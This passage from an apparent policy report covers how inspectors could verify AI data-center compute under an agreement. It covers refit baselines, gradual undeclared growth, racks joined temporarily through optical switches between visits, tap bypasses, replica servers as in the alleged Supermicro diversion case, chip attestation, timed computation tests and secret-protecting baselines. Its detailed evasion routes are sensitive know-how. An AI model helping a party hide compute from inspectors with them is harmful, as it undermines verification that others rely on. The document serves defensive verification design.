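After a large refit, the old record is of little use, so inspectors should make a new one. They already do something similar at Onkalo, where they add each new section of tunnel to their 3D model.

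Inspectors should visit a data hall before a refit starts as well as after it ends. If they come only afterward, any undeclared change from the months before will have disappeared during the work or become part of the new baseline. On the first visit, they should check the old hall against the old baseline. On the second, they should check the new hall against the refit plans, because otherwise they would record its unexplained features as verified.

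Inspectors also need to track where the old accelerators go. A refit of the example building could release 11,520 of them at once, nearly a hundred times as many as leave in an ordinary month. The owner may no longer find them worth the electricity to run, but a state might want them for a secret training site.

Frequent new baselines also make gradual growth harder to notice. Suppose the parties agree that an owner need not give notice of additions smaller than 1 percent of the last verified total. Inspectors visit every quarter and record a new total. Before each visit, the owner adds one rack, or about 0.6 percent. Each comparison shows only one new rack, but after four years the hall has 16 more than the owner declared, an increase of 10 percent.

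The same can happen without any new racks. If the owner replaces the 30 servers that break each month with a model that is 50 percent faster, the hall's computing power grows by about 0.5 percent a month. Over a year that adds 6.25 percent, as much as ten new racks would. The motive may be innocent, because a new generation comes out every year and servers stay in use for five or six years. Toward the end of that time, exact replacements may be hard to buy, and the owner will have to use a newer model.

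Nuclear inspectors call the equivalent problem protracted diversion, in which an operator removes a little material at a time over a long period. For data centers, the inspectorate could use the most recent baseline to find changes since the last visit, and the original declaration to keep a running total of the accelerators and computing power added since it was made. The owner would have to give notice as soon as the total passed the threshold, and the total would reset to zero only when inspectors had verified a new declaration. In the example building, the owner could then add one rack without notice but not a second.

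## Detecting data-center changes that are undone before an inspection

A swapped server stays in its rack, so inspectors can still find it months later, but an owner may undo other changes before the next inspection. If the owner of the example building joined its separate racks into one training machine the day after an inspection and separated them a month later, the next inspectors could find exactly what the last ones recorded. How serious this risk is depends on how long each kind of change takes to make and undo, and on how long the owner needs the change to last.

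### From months to seconds

Power and cooling equipment takes the longest to change. The data center in Ajman still had unfinished foundations more than five months after its builder said work had begun, and a new grid connection usually takes many months. Operators can install and remove trailer-mounted generators faster. xAI installed its first 18 turbines in Southaven within two months, and removed most of its Memphis turbines between spring and October 2025.

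Installing racks takes days to weeks. At the original Colossus, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. An addition may also be useful before it is complete. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes two generations of supercomputers built from TPUs, Google's own accelerators. In the older one, nobody could use any of the 1,024 chips until technicians had installed and tested them all. In the newer one, each rack of 64 chips went into service as soon as it was ready.

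Rewiring cables takes hours to days, or weeks for the largest networks. *Minimal Rewiring* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google typically had to rewire thousands of links each time it expanded a data-center network. Technicians did this at patch panels, boards where they could move short fibers instead of pulling long ones across the hall. *Physical Deployability Matters* (Mogul and Wilkes, 2023) estimates that spending an extra five minutes on each of 10,000 items adds about a week. That is 833 hours of work, which implies a crew of about twenty working 40-hour weeks.

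If each link takes five minutes to install, the same crew could install the example building's smallest network, which has 320 links, in 80 minutes. A full-speed network, with 34,560 links, would take more than three weeks. Using robots would not necessarily be faster. *TopoOpt* (2022) puts the delay at several minutes when a robotic arm moves the fibers.

Software settings are much faster to change. *Gemini* (2021), a paper on data-center networks, says that updating the routing rules on hundreds of switches can take several seconds.

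### Optical circuit switches

Some networks can also change their physical connections in well under a second. An optical circuit switch only redirects light, whereas an ordinary switch reads each packet of data to determine where to send it. Two tiny mirrors steer the beam from one fiber into another, and software can tilt the mirrors to choose a different fiber. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that commercial switches of this kind typically take 10 to 20 milliseconds to change a connection.

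Google uses optical switches to join racks of TPUs. In the TPU v4 machine, copper cables connect the 64 chips within a rack, and 96 optical links run from each rack to the same 48 switches. Joining all 64 racks takes 64 connections in each switch, or 3,072 in total. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports "many tens of thousands" of connection changes per machine per day, enough to replace every connection several times. Software makes these changes because jobs need different numbers of racks. It can also leave racks with no optical path between them, which Jouppi and colleagues recommend for keeping customers apart.

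*Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) describes the same approach in every generation from TPU v4 to TPU 8t. A single TPU 8t machine can have 9,600 chips, nearly as many as the example building, and its optical switches can work around failures "with no human intervention", according to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

Some data-center halls use equipment designed to be reconfigured, so a new configuration is not suspicious in itself. A photograph of the cables in such a hall also looks the same whether the racks are working together or separately.

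Reconfiguring a network with optical switches takes longer than moving their mirrors, because operators still have to move traffic off the affected links and test them afterward. *Jupiter Evolving* reports that in ordinary data-center networks, optical switches made reconfiguration only three times as fast as patch panels did. But an inspectorate should not rely on that delay, because an owner who controls the whole hall can stop all other work there.

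An agreement could make these changes slower. If the owner has declared that the racks are separate, inspectors can ask the owner to unplug the fibers between the racks and the optical switches, and can then seal the empty ports. To reconnect the racks, someone would have to break the seals and plug the fibers back in. The physical speed switch that Scher and Thiergart propose has a similar advantage over a software setting, because a camera can record the switch's position.

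### How long a change has to last

A reversible change is useful only while it is in place. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B. The example building's accelerators can together perform 2.88 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits. If training achieves 40 percent of that, a run of the same size takes

3.8 × 10^25 / (0.4 × 2.88 × 10^19) ≈ 3.3 million seconds

or 38 days. At 8 bits, it would take about 19 days. A change that lasts a month is therefore long enough to train a model of roughly that size in this hall. The most advanced models of 2026 would take longer, but hardware is improving too. Vahdat says that Google built TPU 8t to cut the development of such models from months to weeks.

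An owner would gain little by spending months building a power feed for a five-week training run, and the construction would probably overlap with an inspection. Extra racks might take three weeks to install and one to remove, so the owner could install them, finish the run and remove them between half-yearly visits but not between monthly ones. Software can switch optical links, so the owner could use them for almost all the time between visits. The five weeks would not have to be consecutive, because a training run can stop for an inspection and resume from a saved copy. More frequent announced visits would therefore help against added racks but do little against optically switched links.

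If an agreement also covers shorter runs, such as further training of an existing model, even a change that lasts a few days could matter.

### What a reversed change leaves behind

Slow changes tend to leave more evidence. They require deliveries, contractors and paperwork, and they are harder to remove completely.

| Change | Time to make or undo | What may remain | What can detect it between visits |
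|---|---|---|---|
| Grid feed or cooling plant | Weeks to months | Foundations, utility records, old satellite images | Satellite images, power meters |
| Racks | Days to weeks | Delivery records, unused hoses and breakers, metered energy | Checks at the entrances, cameras |
| Cables | Hours to days, or weeks for a large network | Broken seals, abandoned cables, scratched connectors, link tests | Seals on ports, cameras |
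| Optically switched links and settings | Seconds to minutes | Software logs, power and traffic records | Network taps, traffic and power meters |

Abandoned cables do not necessarily indicate an undeclared change. Mogul and Wilkes say that Google seldom removes old cables when it adds new ones, because a technician might pull out the wrong one or damage something nearby. A data hall with no undeclared changes may therefore contain many unexplained cables. If inspectors record these in the baseline, they can at least tell which cables appeared later.

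Large networks also produce their own records. When Google rewires a network, its software queries each device for its neighbors, compares the results with the plan and tests the new links for errors. Zhao and colleagues also describe a monitor that alerts staff if someone disconnects a link in use. Zu and colleagues report that the TPU v4 machine's management software keeps a copy of the current connections and checks the health of the optical switches.

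The owner controls all these records and could edit them before an inspection. The inspectorate could therefore require the owner to send it a hash of the log every hour. The log itself would stay with the owner. As with the log of repairs, the hashes would reveal later edits but not entries that were false from the start.

People who help make a change can also reveal it after it is undone. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programs among their layers of verification, and note that their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If twenty technicians spend a week laying cables, any of them could report it, while one administrator might be able to change a setting alone.

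### Seals, cameras, gates and meters

To detect changes that leave few traces, inspectors need evidence from the time between visits. Seals are the cheapest source, but their usefulness depends on where inspectors put them. If inspectors seal the doors of all 160 racks and technicians repair 30 servers a month at random, legitimate repairs will break about 108 of the seals in six months.

A sealed cover over each server's unused fast ports would work better. The hall has 2,880 servers, and repairs would break about 180 of these seals in six months. Each broken seal should match an entry in the repair log. Joining all the racks, even through just one port per rack, would break at least 160 more. By the formula for sampling racks, inspectors would need to check 54 seals for a 95 percent chance of finding one of those 160. Someone would have to apply a new seal after a repair about once a day.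 The inspectorate could station a person nearby, or let technicians apply numbered seals in front of a camera.

Scher and Thiergart want cameras in the aisles mainly to keep anyone from removing declared chips, but the cameras can also record who opened which rack and for how long. They cannot show what software is doing, and much of the footage will show routine repairs. Inspectors could use the repair log to find footage from hours when nobody should have been working on the racks.

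Portal monitoring means checking everything that enters or leaves through a site's gates. US inspectors did this for 13 years at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. A server fits on a trolley and a coil of fiber fits in a bag, so a data center would need closer searches than a missile factory. By checking arrivals, including switches and cables, inspectors could detect many additions before anyone installed them.

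A meter that continuously recorded each rack's power use would show when the rack was running and how hard, even if the owner later removed the rack. These records are more useful for estimating how much computing took place than for identifying what kind. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to classify the work from power use alone if a state were trying to cheat, although temporary access to the code might make it feasible.

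### A design for parties that do not trust each other

An owner may suspect the inspectorate of using its instruments to spy, while the inspectorate suspects the owner of tampering with them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a design for this situation. The accelerators sit in closed groups that can communicate with the outside only through links with network taps. A group could be a few hundred accelerators for serving users, but might have to be the whole cluster for training. The taps send hashes of the traffic to the inspectorate, and the owner must later supply the original data for a random sample of them, as with the device that Cankaya and colleagues proposed for the edge of a building.

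An isolated set of computers inside the data center repeats the calculations in the sample and checks whether they followed the rules. At least three separately built systems, trusted by the owner, the inspectorate and a third party, must agree before any result leaves.

The design divides physical checks by how often someone needs to make them:

- **All the time:** who enters and leaves, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps and sensors, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound signals.
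- **At random intervals:** the optical parts that copy or block signals, the sensors themselves, the origin of the monitoring devices, and any seals.

Neither side has to trust chips it did not make, even after inspection. Cankaya thinks seals and cameras help but doubts that any device can soon resist a highly capable state without physical monitoring.

An owner who switched off a tap would interrupt the stream of hashes, and the inspectorate would notice. But a tap cannot detect a cable that goes around it. The design therefore depends on access control, guards and inspections to confirm that the wiring is correct. Cankaya leaves the details of secure installation for later work. DIV could supply some of them by having inspectors verify the wiring when the owner installs the system and re-verify it afterward.

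The racks might also communicate by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is more realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That limit would stop ordinary training, because sending a single 810 GB set of gradients at one kilobit per second would take about 205 years.

The design is still a draft, and false alarms could be a serious problem. A mismatched hash may result from cheating, a software bug or a memory error. The system will not deter much if the owner can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspectorate treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn its usual faults and agreeing in advance how to investigate mismatches.

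### Thirty days in the example building

Suppose the owner has declared 160 separate racks for answering users' questions. Inspectors visit every six months on dates the owner knows. Between two visits, the owner joins the racks for 30 days to train a model, then separates them. The next table compares joining them with new cables and joining them through optical switches whose fibers the inspectors left plugged in.

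| Measure | New cables | Existing optical switches |
|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly scan and count | Nothing, unless some cables remain | Nothing |
| Balance of accelerators | Nothing | Nothing |
| Seals on unused ports | At least 160 broken without a genuine repair | Nothing |
| Cameras in the aisles | Many people working on the racks, twice | Nothing |
| Checks at the entrances | Switches and cables, unless they were already on site | Nothing |
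| Power meters on each rack | All racks pausing and restarting together | The same |
| Traffic leaving the building | Far fewer answers to users for a month | The same |
| Taps on every declared link out of a rack | Missing user traffic, but not the training data on the new cables | Training data that the declared work cannot explain |

At the rate of interruptions Meta reported, a training run across the whole example building would stop all the racks at once five or six times a day, which rarely happens when racks work separately. The pauses might not be obvious in the building's power draw, because some operators smooth out sudden changes in power to protect the grid.

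Combining the records makes the evidence stronger. If the hall normally averages 16 MW and rises to 20 MW for 30 days, it uses an extra 2,880 megawatt-hours. The owner could attribute that to more customers, but not if traffic to users fell sharply in the same month. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a large internal job that ran on each rack separately. The inspectorate would have specific dates to ask about and could request the hashed data from the taps.

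More frequent unannounced visits could catch the cables. A visit on a random day in each half-year would have about a one-in-six chance of falling within the 30 days. Once inspectors were at the gate, whether they found the links would depend on how quickly the owner could remove them. At five minutes per link, twenty technicians could remove 320 links in 80 minutes, so two hours' notice would give them enough time. Removing the 3,840 links in a network with 12 ports per rack would take them 16 hours.

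Re-verification alone can therefore detect a temporary change only if inspectors reach the equipment before the owner can undo the change, or if the change leaves a trace they can recognize. Added racks usually meet one of these conditions, and cables sometimes do. Changes to optically switched links and settings meet neither, so continuous monitoring has to detect them, and the inspectors' job is then to check the monitors.

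That is a smaller job than searching the hall for every possible change. Inspectors would confirm that the cameras still covered the aisles, that no power bypassed the meters and that each tap was on the only path out of its rack. They could check a sample of the taps instead of all of them. If a forbidden training run needed at least 40 of the 160 racks, with the tap on each bypassed, opening about 12 racks at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bypassed tap.

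The monitors do not have to work perfectly. If they fail for 1 percent of a half-year, the gap is less than two days, or about 6 percent of the 30-day run. The greater danger is that someone uses the gap to install a cable that bypasses a tap, because the cable would keep working after the monitors came back. After any failure long enough for a technician to reach a rack, inspectors should check the wiring again without waiting for the next scheduled visit.

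## Confirming that equipment is genuine while protecting the operator's secrets

Counts, seals and repair logs all depend on each server being the model on its label. A US criminal case suggests that inspectors should check this.

### The server-diversion case

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people associated with the server maker Supermicro. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of AI servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the group sent many of them to China without a license, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also allege that the defendants hid this by showing non-working replicas, labeled as the real servers, to the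 manufacturer's auditors and later to a US export officer.

One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He did so under a deal with prosecutors, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and the court will sentence him in September 2027. Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) gives March 2027 as his trial date, but EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published in December, reports that he is due in court on May 3. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is still at large. Supermicro is not a defendant, and prosecutors have yet to prove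 their case against Liaw and Chang.

The company's auditors recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, EconoTimes reports. If the allegations are true, they may have counted correctly without learning where the real servers were. Running all 2,107 in a warehouse would have been impractical, because at 10 kW each they would have needed 21 MW, more than the whole IT load of the example building. But the auditors only needed to switch on a few to detect replicas. If half of the units had been replicas, five chosen at random would have included at least one replica 97 percent of the time.

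A scan, a photograph or a serial number shows what a machine looks like and what it is called, but inspectors have to test the machine to find out what it does. In the example building, the owner could leave replicas in the racks and move the real accelerators to a secret site, or could put faster accelerators in the old cases. Some tests that reveal a replica would miss a faster chip. Boxed spares are the easiest items to replace with replicas, because nobody expects them to be running.

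### Weighing equipment and measuring its power

Weighing is the least intrusive test. Inspectors can do it in a few minutes with an ordinary pallet scale, without opening the machine. It would expose a hollow replica, and could distinguish a full GB300 rack, at about 1,500 kg, from a Vera Rubin rack, at about 1,800 kg. However, an owner can add metal to a replica to match the expected weight, and a server may weigh almost the same after an upgrade. Weighing an installed rack would require disconnecting its hoses and cables, so the method is better suited to equipment that is arriving, leaving or kept as a spare.

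A power meter shows whether the equipment is running. Each rack in the example building has 18 servers, which share 125 kW, or about 7 kW each. If one of them were a non-working replica, the rack would draw 5.6 percent less at full load, which a meter accurate to 1 percent would easily detect. The test requires little beyond the meter and a few minutes at full load. But it is weak evidence of what the equipment is, because an electric heater also draws power, and the owner can limit a faster accelerator to the power of a slower one.

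*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Power monitoring is ready for coarse detection, but no published study has measured how often other heavy computing is mistaken for AI training. A whole-building meter can also miss training that uses only a small share of the building's power. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kW, or less than 1 percent of the example building's load.

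Software can look for more specific patterns, such as how hard the chips and their memory are working. In one set of tests, it recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy. If it were wrong about one rack in 20, it would misclassify eight of the example building's 160 racks even if nothing were amiss. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these methods against an operator who disguises the work.

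### Opening a sample of servers

Inspectors can open a server and compare its circuit boards, memory and chip markings with those of a reference server, which the inspectorate should buy itself. The tools are available now. The main drawbacks are lost computing time and the risk of damage, since a technician has to lift the cooling plate in a liquid-cooled server to expose the chip.

Suppose this takes two hours per server, and the owner has refitted every server in eight of the 160 racks. By the earlier sampling calculation, inspectors have to open one server in each of 49 racks for a 95 percent chance of finding a refitted one, which would take 98 hours.

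Someone could still forge the markings on a chip. A laboratory could compare the chip's internal structure with that of one known to be genuine, but might have to cut the chip open and destroy it. The parties could agree to send a few chips a year to a laboratory that the owner does not control, and to compensate the owner for them.

Nuclear inspectors developed a similar practice. In 1969, at the West Valley reprocessing plant in New York, IAEA inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied readings from its instruments. Monitors working for the plant's customers later began sending diluted samples to their own laboratories. Ehinger and Johnson explain that the IAEA eventually did the same because it had learned it needed more independent measurements.

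### Cryptographic identity

Some accelerators contain a secret key that can prove which chip is responding. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public certificate from the manufacturer. A recording of an earlier answer would fail the check because the number is different each time. The check is quick and software could run it on all 11,520 accelerators, so it takes much less work than opening servers.

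The signature proves that a chip with the right key answered, but not that the chip is in the box in front of the inspector. A device inside a replica could forward the number to the real chip in another country and return its answer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to measure how long the answer takes to reach trusted servers at known locations. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 km of the server. This can help determine which region a chip is in, but it is not precise enough to identify the room.

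Inspectors on site can get stronger evidence by disconnecting every network cable from the server except their own before they send the number. They would also need to rule out a hidden radio link.

According to Avellar, the timing method could be in use within about a year and would cost relatively little because it relies on functions already built into chips. But it reveals little about chips in transit or storage, and the alleged replicas were in a warehouse. An agreement between rival states would also have to address the manufacturer's power to issue certificates, because a state might worry that a foreign chipmaker's government could order the company to certify false identities.

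A chip that securely counted its own operations could show how much work it had done as well as which chip it was. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations and data traffic, but its designers intended the counters for finding faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat because software close to the hardware can access them. One proposal would instead add as many as 10,000 small security circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion.

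No working prototype of such a meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would need another four years to become widespread. If work started in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. For treaties, Ansari recommends hardware that reliably shows tampering, much as a seal does, because tamper-proof hardware may be impossible.

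### A timed computation

The most intrusive of these tests takes over the hall's accelerators for a few minutes. Multiplying large tables of numbers is a suitable task because it is the kind of work accelerators do in training, and because a much slower computer can check the answer:

1. The inspector sends a random starting number, from which an accelerator generates two tables, A and B, each with n rows and n columns.
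2. The accelerator multiplies them to get a table C and returns a hash of C before a deadline. It sends C itself later, so that the transfer does not affect the timing.
3. After receiving the hash, the inspector picks a random column r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr.

If C is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half of the time. After ten checks with different columns, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. (This assumes exact arithmetic, so a real test would have to allow for rounding.)

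The multiplication takes about 2n³ operations, and each check takes about 6n². With n = 100,000, the accelerator must perform 2 × 10^15 operations, which takes 0.8 seconds at the declared model's full 16-bit speed of 2.5 petaflops. Ten checks take 6 × 10^11 operations, about 3,000 times fewer.

Inspectors should test all the racks at the same time, while the hall is disconnected from the outside, and give each accelerator its own problem. Otherwise, one working rack could compute the answers for several replicas. They should also bring their own timer and checking computer, because reading the result from the owner's screen would repeat the weakness of the early inspections at West Valley.

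Ten minutes of testing uses 1,920 accelerator-hours. At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, that costs $5,760, plus the cost of stopping and restarting users' jobs. The mathematics is ready to use, but rival states would still need to agree on the software, the deadline and how to isolate the hall.

A correct answer on time is strong evidence that the hardware is at least as fast as declared, so requiring one would expose non-working replicas. It does not rule out faster hardware, because a faster chip can wait before answering.

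Inspectors can narrow that gap by measuring power during the test. At 8 bits, a declared rack performs up to 360 petaflops and draws 125 kW. Rubin accelerators, at Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kW each, would need only about 51 kW for the same work. The test has to use 8-bit numbers because at 16 bits Rubin would draw about 112 kW, which is harder to distinguish from 125 kW. Even at 8 bits, the owner could give the Rubin chips extra work to bring their power draw up to 125 kW, so inspectors still have to open a few servers.

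The reliability of all five tests depends on who carries them out. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* reports that the indictment alleges Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The inspectorate should therefore choose both the inspectors and the machines they test. Avellar suggests that accredited private auditors could do some export checks, but no accreditation system exists yet.

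### How nuclear inspectors protect secrets

An honest owner has good reason to object to a detailed scan and a network map, because they could show a competitor how the owner cools and connects the accelerators. The same records could show an attacker where the fibers enter, which doors lead to the power equipment, and which switches would stop the whole hall if they failed. If an inspectorate stored the baselines of every declared site in one database, a single theft could expose them all.

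Under paragraph 8 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can have it examine especially sensitive design documents on the state's own premises. The documents can stay there as long as the agency can readily examine them again. If both sides seal the cabinet that holds them, the operator cannot replace a drawing unnoticed between visits, and inspectors cannot take a copy away.

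Inspectors can also verify a secret indirectly. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing instruments to check containers of plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing classified details. Each instrument compared its measurements with agreed limits behind an "information barrier" and showed inspectors only a green or red light. Inspectors could learn, for example, that a container held more than a certain mass of plutonium, but not the exact amount.

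Operating records can also provide indirect evidence. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors copied readings from the operator's paper chart recorders for 25 tanks. The operator controlled the recorders but would have had to falsify several of them consistently to support a false story. Ehinger and Johnson also report that giving inspectors open access to files at the plant saved the operators work, so secrecy can mean more work for the operator.

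The Additional Protocol also allows "managed access", under which a state can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, for example by covering a control panel or switching off a screen. The restrictions must not stop the agency from providing credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

### A baseline that stays in the building

A data-center agreement could combine these methods. The full baseline, including scans, photographs, serial numbers and the network map, would stay in the example building on an encrypted drive, inside a safe that the owner and the inspectorate each seal.

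The owner, the inspectorate and a neutral party could each hold part of the key, so that any two of them could unlock the drive together. In a simple version, the key is 7, the value of the line y = 7 + 3x at x = 0. The three parties receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. Real systems use much larger numbers and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit.

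After the first inspection, only a hash of the baseline would leave the building. The inspectorate could use the hash later to confirm that nobody had altered the drive. The owner should add a long random number to the record before hashing it. Otherwise, the inspectorate could guess parts of a simple record, such as a list of connections, and test each guess against the hash.

On the next visit, inspectors would scan the hall again with a scanner that also stays on site. A computer with no network connection would compare the two records and list the differences, with the approximate position, size and type of each. Only this list would leave the site. A scan with a billion points takes up about 12 GB, while a list of 360 differences at 100 bytes each takes up 36 KB, so the owner can read the list line by line and object to anything that reveals too much.

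Both sides also have to trust the comparison computer. The inspectorate could bring several identical machines and let the owner pick one at random to run the comparison and another to take apart. Neither machine would leave the building afterward. To test the software, inspectors could move a few objects before the scan without telling the owner's staff which ones, then check whether they all appeared on the list.

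Each protection for the owner makes it harder for inspectors to detect something:

| Concession to the owner | What inspectors lose | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The full baseline stays on site | The chance to study it between visits, or at all if the owner refuses entry | An encrypted copy with the neutral party |
| Only a list of differences leaves | Changes that the software misses or ignores as too small | Hidden test objects, and closer scans of random areas |
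| Rack doors stay closed during scans | Any view of the servers inside | A random sample of opened racks |
| Only the number of links per room leaves | The chance to notice links rearranged within a room | A sample of cables traced on site |
| A video tour replaces a visit | Free choice of where to look, and confidence that the picture is real | Visits at random or after an anomaly |
| One room stays closed | Everything inside it | Checks of the cables and pipes that enter it |

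The encrypted copy would weaken the owner's protection, because the inspectorate and the neutral party could open it together without the owner. An owner who distrusts both might not agree to the copy. In that case, the agreement should at least treat refusing to open the safe as a violation in itself.

Video tours save money, but Avellar warns that an operator can stage them or falsify them with AI. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but expensive, and suggests reserving them for high-risk cases. For a hall with 11,520 accelerators, a video tour would be a poor substitute for at least some on-site inspections.

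Keeping one room closed can be acceptable if inspectors can establish an upper limit on the equipment it could contain. If the only power cable into the room can carry 32 amperes at 400 volts in three phases, or about 22 kW, it can power about a dozen accelerators at 1.7 kW each. This limit holds only if inspectors can check the walls and floor for other cables, and it would be higher for more efficient chips. A 1 MW cable could power eight full racks, so inspectors would need to go inside.

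Disputes are harder to resolve when the evidence cannot leave the building. If the list shows a new rack and the owner denies it exists, other governments have only the inspectorate's word to rely on. The agreement could allow a small panel, chosen in advance by both sides, to examine the relevant part of the two scans on site. The panel would publish only its finding on the rack, and the rest of the baseline would stay in the safe.
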